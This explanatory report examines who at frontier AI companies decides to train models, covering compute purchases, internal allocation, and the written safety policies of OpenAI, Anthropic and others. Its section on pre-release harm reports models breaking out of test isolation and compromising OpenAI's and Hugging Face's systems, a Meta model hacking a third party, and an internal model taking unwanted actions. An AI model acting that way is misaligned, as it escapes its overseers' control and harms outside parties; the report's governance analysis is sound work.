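# Who decides to train a frontier AI model, and what they know when they decide

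## What does it mean to decide to train a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability of its time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. It consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. During training, computers set these numbers by adjusting them little by little while the model processes text, images and practice tasks. Engineers don't write them by hand, and the company finds out what the model can do largely by testing it afterwards.

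Deciding to train such a model is different from deciding to release it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers might argue that their systems are safe, counts designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as "development", and giving a system to users or using it for real tasks as "deployment". Many of the companies' safety policies concentrate on tests before public deployment. METR, an independent group that tests models for dangerous abilities, objected to that emphasis in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), arguing that a company can endanger the public with a model it has never released.

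### From test run to release

Work on a new model begins with small runs, which researchers use to learn which ideas work before anyone pays for a full-size run. These experiments are commonly called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Each costs little compared with the full run, but research as a whole costs far more than the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went into the final runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. The final run's share of the actual computation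 is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

In pre-training, which comes next, the model learns to predict huge amounts of data and so picks up broad knowledge of language, facts and images. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. The result is a "base model", which has this broad knowledge but isn't yet adapted to a particular use. A company that stops halfway can keep the partly trained model but can't recover the chip time already used.

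Then the company refines the base model, mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the answers. A model only makes predictions during pre-training, but during RL it may also run code, use tools and reach other computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk work for that reason. RL also has no natural end, so developers typically alternate between training and testing until someone decides the results are good enough to stop.

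Internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff and systems, usually follows. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern such use, starts from the premise that companies will use the most advanced systems internally first. Public release comes last. The company may offer the model through its own service, which lets it withdraw the model later, or publish the weights for download, after which it cannot recall the copies.

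In practice, the stages overlap, and companies often train a released model further instead of building a new one from scratch.

METR argues that training is "much less reversible" than either internal use or release through a service, even though training comes first. A company can end the harm outsiders could do with a service by switching it off, and can end the harm from internal use by barring its staff from using the model. But once a model exists, someone can steal its weights, even if the company never trains it further. The company can delete the weights, but that would destroy what it paid for and do nothing about a copy that had already been stolen.

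### Five decisions

"The decision to train" is shorthand for at least five choices.

1. Committing computing power. A company orders chips and data centres, or rents them, well before it knows exactly what it will run on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its budget for 2025. The order does not settle the use. Chips can train models, run experiments or serve customers, and an owner can let them to a rival: SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

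2. Choosing the design. Someone settles how large the model will be, which data it will learn from, and how to divide the effort between pre-training and RL. More chips need not mean a bigger run. OpenAI had raised training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models. GPT-5 broke the pattern, as the title of Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* records.

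3. Launching pre-training. This is the last choice before the new weights exist, and so the last at which refusing removes the risk of theft altogether. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management before the final run, when it is least burdensome. METR goes further and asks companies to forecast what a model will be able to do, and not to build one that their safeguards cannot handle.

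4. Launching or extending an RL run. A company can take one base model through many rounds of RL, and each round may add abilities that the last set of tests did not cover. In September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. On that view, carrying on needs a justification of its own.

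5. Continuing or stopping after a warning. The warning may be a test result, an incident or an automatic alarm. OpenAI's pauses of 2026 prove that a company can stop training itself, and not merely hold back a release.

These decisions are made on very different timescales. Companies budget for chips by the year. In August 2026, OpenAI described an alarm system that pages its safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The people deciding may therefore range from a chief executive at the start to whichever employees are on call later.

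The early choices also influence the later ones. Once a company has paid for the chips, every idle day costs money, so refusing to go ahead costs much more when the run is ready to start than it would have at the design stage. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tightening the security of its research systems in 2026. Some say over the first decision may therefore give a person more influence than firm control over the fifth.

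### Kinds of power

At each of these points a person or body can hold one of several powers, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

- To decide is to be able to start, change or stop the work on one's own authority.
- To approve is to hold a key that others need. Nobody may proceed until the holder agrees, so silence stops the work.
- To veto is to be able to stop a decision that others favour. Here silence lets the work go ahead, and a holder who hears of a run too late has no veto in practice.
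- To delay is to hold the work up for a time, after which others may resume it over the holder's objections.
- To advise is to make a recommendation that the decision-maker may reject.
- To be told is to receive information, before or after the event, with no formal say in what follows.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for severe risks, shows why the wording matters. A staff body called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, "provides oversight of these decisions", which could mean anything from vetoing them to receiving a quarterly briefing. When OpenAI first set the committee up, its task was to advise the full board by making recommendations, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*,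 an article in Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter.

It is less clear whether the alarm system gives the teams on call a veto. They can pause a run, but OpenAI did not say in its August account who may restart it, or on what grounds. If their superiors can restart it the next morning, the teams can only delay the run.

Rules also attach these powers to only some decisions. The *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical". At the "High" level, OpenAI requires security controls during development but saves most of its other safeguards for deployment. The framework calls on the company to halt further development only at the "Critical" level, where the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three companies' policies, likewise lists halting development alongside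 halting deployment as a response to inadequate safeguards.

Learning of a run is the weakest power, but it still lets a regulator ask questions or a board member call a meeting. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes what companies should report about the models they use internally, both publicly and in the confidential reports that regulators receive under laws in California and New York and a European code of practice.

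### How harm can come before release

For most products, testing before sale is enough because the main danger is to the buyer. METR gives car crash tests as an example. It argues that powerful AI is more like dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands precautions long before anyone uses the result. It describes three ways an unreleased model can do harm.

Theft is the simplest risk that exists before a model is released. A model that can help design a weapon is dangerous whoever holds its weights, and a thief need not keep the safeguards the company would have added for customers. Testing before release does little to prevent theft, since the weights are already on the company's computers and could be stolen during the tests.

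Another risk is misuse by insiders. Employees can use a powerful model for their own purposes, or a small group of leaders can use it in secret. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways internal use differs: the company may configure the model differently, give it privileged access to its systems, and use it for high-stakes work. The paper adds that nobody outside the company is watching. When customers find a fault in a released model, they complain in public, and companies often respond. By contrast, the American drug regulator sees trial plans and results before and during testing, well before a drug is sold.

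The third danger is the model itself. An AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, may pursue goals nobody intended. METR warned that this could happen during training as well as in internal use. Models at this stage may also behave worse than the versions customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

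When METR wrote in January 2025, this was mostly a forecast. By the summer of 2026 there were cases. OpenAI acknowledged in its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models had broken out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests, in which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to a news report that the Office of Rep. Lieu posted as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing firm misconfigured the model's internet access.

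Both cases seem to have arisen in testing. They show that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, which is METR's main claim, but they are weaker evidence about training runs themselves. The record for internal use is milder. OpenAI described an internally deployed model that took actions its users did not want. Engineers replayed some of those episodes under a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be low severity.

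OpenAI has since organised its safeguards around this longer view. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate phases, with containment as the main protection during research.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, outsiders know little about how companies develop their most advanced models, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. Any account of who decided what has to draw on sources that vary in strength.

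Sworn testimony and securities filings rank first as evidence because lying in them risks legal penalties. Testimony can show what people did and who overruled whom, but only as far as witnesses remember and lawyers chose to ask. Filings are better evidence of a company's finances than of what people argued. Denain and Wu call the documents that companies publish before selling shares their best source so far on research computing. Their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from such filings, while Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending trace back to reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times*.

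Incident reports and outside assessments also show how companies act. A company picks what goes into its own report, so the unflattering parts deserve the most trust. For example, OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools.

A published policy is the best evidence of who holds authority on paper and of what a company intended when it published it, but it cannot show that anyone followed it. Companies also rewrite their policies. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain abilities, then softened the language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). One company may also have several overlapping policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that it and the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

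Press accounts are weaker evidence, even when the company is their source. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's own post that day referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The difference matters because a Critical finding triggers the halt in OpenAI's rules.

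Accounts from unnamed sources are the weakest evidence. Obsolete quoted an unnamed former OpenAI employee who said that at one point only one person in a safety role there had any real power. The remark may well be accurate, but readers cannot tell what the employee was in a position to see or whether a grievance motivated it. It needs support from a document or a named witness before readers can draw a conclusion from it about who was able to stop a training run.

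## Who allocates the computing power, and when is the money committed?

A training run uses chips that were ordered before the model was designed. The documents Anthropic filed in autumn 2026 to sell shares to the public show most clearly how early the money is committed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by November the company had purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion of that was due within twelve months. Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

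Some of these contracts are for capacity that won't be available for years. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) found that the October version of the filing included $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and twenty years, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Nobody at Anthropic can know yet what a model trained in 2031 will be able to do, or whether training it will be wise.

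Some contracts bind much more firmly than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. Its May 2026 agreements with SpaceX are much looser. Under the terms Willison (2026) quoted from SpaceX's filing, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore end a contract worth roughly $45 billion by paying about $3.75 billion for the notice period.

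### What the buyers are forecasting

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, revenue may not cover the bills. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

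Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." Rao spends 30 to 40% of his time on computing power. The company models customer demand from the bottom up, estimates what it will need to stay at the frontier, and works backwards from a range of scenarios covering one to two years.

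These are forecasts of sales and of the pace of research. They can include a future model's dangers only as a guess, because there is no model to test yet. But the order still limits how large a training run the company can attempt later, and it creates bills that the company can pay only if its models succeed commercially. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown enough to cover its computing bills. Zinner (2026) calculated in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later.

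At OpenAI it is harder to identify one person responsible for buying computing power. The company's data-centre chief left around the start of September 2026, after OpenAI had split most of the job among three executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, treats computing as one system that includes data centres, chips, frontier models and consumer products. If the company budgets this way, it buys much of its capacity for no particular model.

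Suppliers also have some control over computing power. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own computing needs first. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, could withdraw its chips in three months. A rival can therefore delay Anthropic's training for reasons unrelated to safety. To depend less on these suppliers, Anthropic has begun leasing data centres that outside partners will run for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years.

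### Who divides it up

The most detailed accounts of what happens next come from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview, Chen said that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, list about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, try to understand each one, rank them, and allocate computing power to match. Researchers try to get around the ranking with "backroom deals" for chips. Chen said the hardest part was telling people that OpenAI couldn't fund their project.

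By June 2026 the two were trying to allocate more of the computing power themselves. Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that OpenAI was concentrating on fewer projects. Each research group gets large blocks of computing power for three to five big bets, plus a flexible pool that its managers can hand out as they like. One group works on pre-training, another on RL, and a third on both alignment (making models behave as intended) and the later stages of training. Alignment therefore competes for computing power with the work of making models more capable, and the same two people decide between them.

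Chen's account of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, illustrates how a new kind of run can come about. Pre-training followed by a round of refinement was working well, and colleagues asked why the company should put resources into anything else. Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left, were convinced that models could learn to reason through problems step by step, but it took "a lot of steering" to persuade the whole company. Chen describes no single moment when somebody decided to train o1. The project got some chips, its results persuaded people, and its share grew until a large run was the obvious next step. Anyone who wanted to object would have had to do so during the allocation rounds, when the project was still one of hundreds.

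Chen and Pachocki divide up only the research share of the computing power. The larger split, between research and products such as ChatGPT, involves executives outside the research organisation, and those executives have changed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took charge of the product business after Fidji Simo left in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026). By late August he was running the company day to day while Sam Altman remained chief executive, according to Parekh's *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (2026), which cites an article in The Verge. Any account from 2025 of who sets the split is therefore out of date. Brockman very likely has a large say in it now, but his job title doesn't prove that he makes the final decision.

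Anthropic allocates computing power in meetings. Rao said each team presents what it would do with more, and the group then discusses the likely return. Because Anthropic can run most kinds of work on any of its three main types of chip, it can change the allocation at fairly short notice. It keeps a minimum amount for model development, even if this makes it harder to serve customers. Rao also said Anthropic could bring in billions of dollars by selling the computing power its own staff use. He describes the decisions as what "we" decide, without specifying who settles disagreements between teams.

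Rao's floor matters to anyone hoping to slow a training run because, when chips are short, Anthropic protects the development of new models first and asks its customer business to adjust.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab differ because each belongs to a company with many other uses for its chips. Google must also supply outside customers, including Anthropic. The parent company therefore decides the lab's share before the lab makes any choices of its own. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. Such estimates are based on chip counts, so they can't be used to identify the executive who assigns the chips.

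Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, which told investors that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting out part of its capacity there and at the older Colossus site. The statement doesn't name the person who decided on that split, but Musk is the obvious candidate because he controls SpaceX.

### The 20% promise

OpenAI's promise to its "superalignment" team is the best available test of whether public commitments of computing power bind a company. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to research how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It pledged the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, but the team lasted less than a year.

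Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. Leadership set computing budgets each quarter and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including "flex" requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals but may not have made them. A team member gave a similar account in May 2024, reported by OODA Loop, saying that the team often could not get even a fraction of what OpenAI had promised. Leike resigned that month and said publicly that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. The lowest figure for the team's share, 1 to 2%, comes from a later New Yorker investigation, as summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

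Growth in OpenAI's total computing power could explain part of the gap, because the pledge covered a fifth of what the company had in mid-2023, and that fixed amount would become a smaller share as the total grew. But for growth alone to turn 20% into 2%, capacity would have had to increase tenfold in about ten months, which is hard to believe. The four-year term is a better defence. The pledge didn't specify how much was due in the first year, so OpenAI could have delivered very little at the start and still claimed to be on schedule. That defence became irrelevant once the company disbanded the team with three years left.

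Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so these reports may not be fully independent. But they agree on the main point, and Leike's resignation under his own name is consistent with them. Despite the pledge, the team apparently had to request chips each quarter, like any other group at OpenAI, from people who could refuse. There was no agreed way to measure the 20%, and nobody outside the leadership could enforce the pledge.

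Anthropic's minimum allocation of computing power for model development has no firmer legal basis, as far as Rao described it. It probably holds because the people who could lower it most want the models.

### What a final run costs

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research computing on the final runs of released models depends on several assumptions. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter are projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion a year for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of each final run, including models released up to early 2025 because release comes some months after the spending.

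The conclusion doesn't depend much on the two-year assumption. If we assumed three years instead, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be about 8%. If we counted only the $1 billion, the share would be about 12%. Chen confirmed the general pattern in December 2025, when he said that OpenAI uses more computing power for exploration than for training the finished model.

Most of the money for final runs went on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI put its run at between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Taking the (geometric) middle of each range gives

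63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The run cost about $130 million if all three figures were at the bottom of their ranges, and about $1.2 billion if all were at the top. Even the higher estimate is less than a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion.

That run probably ended in September 2024, and budgets have grown greatly since. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's reading of figures reported in The Information. If final runs took a tenth of the research and training spending, as they did at OpenAI, Anthropic's cost around $400 million for the year, spread over several models. This estimate is rough because the tenth comes from another company in an earlier year. Denain and Wu found a higher share at MiniMax, but it falls to about 12% if they leave out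 the company's video models.

### What an idle month costs

The same figures show what it costs to stop. Suppose a company halts a run on 100,000 H100s, pays $2 per chip per hour, and leaves the chips idle for 30 days:

100,000 chips × 720 hours × $2 = $144 million.

Over Epoch AI's whole range for the GPT-4.5 cluster, the bill would be between $43 million and $216 million.

The sums are much larger in 2026. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra, or about $3.3 billion a month. If research and training still took the 60% share they had in 2025, leaving all of their capacity unused for a month would waste around $2 billion, though halting one run would waste far less.

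However, stopping a run need not leave its chips idle. Rao said that Anthropic uses its chips interchangeably for developing models, internal work and serving customers. In the third quarter, the company was so short of capacity that it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing, which it blamed for most of the fall in its margins. If Anthropic had paused a large run that summer, it could have moved at least some of those chips to serving customers and rented less computing elsewhere, which might even have saved money in the short term.

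So the rental bill can overstate the cost of pausing, at least for a company with customers waiting. The company probably loses more from the delay to its next model. Rao called the returns to having the most capable model "extremely high", and gave that as the reason for protecting model development even when there isn't enough computing power for customers. A chief financial officer can easily calculate the cost of idle chips, but the loss from a month's delay is harder to estimate. It depends on what the model would have been able to do and what competitors release in the meantime, and nobody knows either at the time of the decision.

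## Who may approve or refuse training under the companies' written rules?

The people who buy and divide up computing power decide mainly on cost, demand and scientific promise. Companies deal with danger separately, in their frontier safety policies. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's requires anyone's approval before a large training run starts. Both give certain people authority over "development", which includes training, but that authority mostly applies once there is a model to test.

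### Anthropic: a report every few months

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fifth that year, took effect on 8 July 2026. It centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic commits to publishing every three to six months. In each report, the company weighs the dangers of its models against their benefits and explains why it is or isn't going ahead.

Anthropic's staff experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak reasoning, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on "any downstream deployment or development plans". In the ordinary case, they approve the report before sending it, with their decision and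 the internal comments, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the trustees who elect most of the board.

The one exception concerns marginal risk. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger because competitors' models already pose much the same risks. If this argument plays "a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report.

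How often Anthropic needs its board's approval depends on what counts as a major role for marginal risk in the justification. Where marginal risk is only part of the justification, Anthropic has to add an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of going ahead and its own efforts to warn the public, but it doesn't need the board's approval. The policy doesn't say who decides whether the role is major. Presumably the RSO does, since the job includes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. If so, one of the two people whose decision might need the board's approval could determine whether it does.

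The scope of the reports limits their influence over training much more. A report must cover every model that Anthropic has released. It must also cover a model in internal use if Anthropic judges that the model could sabotage important work or automate research, and that these risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research must be included. Reports don't have to cover planned training runs or models still in pre-training, because those models are not yet in use.

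Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 June and starts pre-training a new model on 15 June. If the run lasts 122 days, the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, it ends on 15 October, but the next report may come as late as 1 December. Even a report in September could leave the new model out. The chief executive and the RSO rule on development plans when they approve a report, so they might have considered the run when they approved the June report, but reports don't have to list planned runs.

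Updates between reports also explain decisions only after they are made. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The next report must discuss whether such decisions still seem reasonable.

Anthropic (2026) formalised regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust in April, in version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The current text lists model training among the subjects of these briefings, so the trust may hear about training sooner. The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. None of these provisions gives the trust a say over a particular training run.

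Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second is when every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Otherwise, Anthropic no longer pledges to pause, though it added in version 3.1 that it remains free to do so.

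### What the RSO can refuse

Anthropic's policy lists "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments" among the RSO's duties. This is the closest thing in the policy to a power over training runs. Read broadly, it means a large run cannot start until the RSO agrees.

Anthropic doesn't define the word "relevant", so the RSO's authority over training depends largely on how the officer interprets it. Starting a four-month run is plainly a development decision, but so is starting a small experiment, and nobody would expect the RSO to sign off on hundreds of those. The policy would allow an assertive officer to insist on approving every large run, or a more cautious one to approve only Risk Reports.

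The RSO also monitors whether the policy has enough resources and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic gives a deployment partnership as an example of such a contract, so it is unclear whether the RSO would review an order for chips.

The policy doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. It gives the decision to both of them, so presumably either can refuse. But the RSO is an employee, and the policy sets no fixed term for the post or special protection against removal.

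Other staff have ways to check the RSO's work. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Before July 2026, it went to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report that concerns the RSO. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The firm could discover that the RSO never signed a Risk Report, but would struggle to fault the RSO for not signing off on a training run.

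### OpenAI: advice, decision and review

OpenAI wrote the current version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework's process usually starts with a deployment. It applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, to AI agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff will use them, and to major changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, chosen because it can repeat them quickly for each new model. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which oversees the framework. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for deeper study, such as trials with human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG reviews a Safeguards Report and judges whether the planned protections are sufficient. It may recommend going ahead, ask for more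 evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment.

All these recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

The SAG is weak by design. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't stop or delay a decision by withholding its advice. Its recommendations should also be as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible, which makes the group more likely to propose an extra safeguard than a halt.

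The SAG's real authority is over definitions and findings. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to mass harm, and in doubtful cases it decides whether the framework covers a model. If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the chief executive can still go ahead, but the finding must be on file, and employees may ask for a summary of it.

According to an appendix, "oversight" by the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) means that the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and that the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. This gives the board a veto, but leadership doesn't have to wait for the directors' approval before going ahead. The board's legal power to veto comes from OpenAI's corporate documents, not from the framework.

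Outsiders cannot easily tell who makes the final decision at OpenAI. Under the company's framework, Sam Altman, as chief executive, could make these decisions himself or delegate them to Greg Brockman or anyone else, including an executive responsible for the research under review. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce his choice.

### When a model is "Critical"

OpenAI's framework deals most directly with training at its "Critical" level, where it requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

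OpenAI applies the same rule to models that it forecasts will become Critical. That wording could cover a run before it starts, since a forecast doesn't need a finished model. If forecasts suggest severe risk during development, OpenAI also commits to choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and assessing it under the framework. However, the framework doesn't assign anyone to make these forecasts or set a deadline for them, so a run that nobody assessed in advance would break no clear rule.

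OpenAI rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and by the time a model met it, the company would have trained several generations of models under the lower standard. An earlier trigger is an AI research scientist better than any human, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a model qualifies.

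OpenAI's wording is also ambiguous about when the halt ends. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI ends the halt once it has "specified" adequate safeguards, but elsewhere it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Depending on which wording applies, training could resume once the company had written down a standard or only once the protections worked.

OpenAI had to apply this rule in 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had paused some training, but by 18 August some Astra runs and tests were going ahead under its strictest security rules, while many others waited for upgrades. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections against harmful hacking, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

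OpenAI may still train and even release a model rated Critical, but it must add protections, and it judges when it has added enough. The rating led the company to hold back work that didn't meet the new security standard. But OpenAI was also reacting to its models' attack on Hugging Face, so the rule wasn't the only cause of the delays.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it seems not to have finished in time. The company was still rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, on the day of the August announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training guidelines.

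### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

The newer document sets a lower bar for harm. It counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the older one starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the newer document covers fewer situations. OpenAI applies it to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use, for which it considers only the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The document doesn't cover a model that is still in training and that nobody is using.

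Even so, the document does say that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added protections, but it makes no matching promise to stop developing it. A manager who found the risk too high could therefore comply with this document and still let training continue, unless the Preparedness Framework required a halt.

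This document doesn't give the approving official's name or title either. OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the European code, and the subsidiary's board oversees these risks for European purposes. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sees material changes to the document, but neither it nor the board has to approve a training run.

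### Other companies

By early 2026, 11 other companies had followed Anthropic in adopting similar rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. The versions that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in 2025 show how each designed its process, but companies rewrite these policies often, and some of the details have probably changed since.

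Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". The original version, from May 2024, provided for pausing development if safeguards weren't ready, but also let the company respond with "additional protocols" instead. Under the February 2025 version, when tests showed a model nearing one of these levels, staff drew up a response plan for internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council to approve. In September 2025, the company extended its reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

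Microsoft and Meta made firmer promises about development. In February 2025, Microsoft committed to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk that it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. The executives responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates, decided on deployment. Meta's policy of the same month committed it to stop developing a model if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Researchers inside and outside Meta contributed to the assessment, and senior decision-makers reviewed it. Both commitments applied only after someone had found the danger, which normally requires at least a partly trained model.

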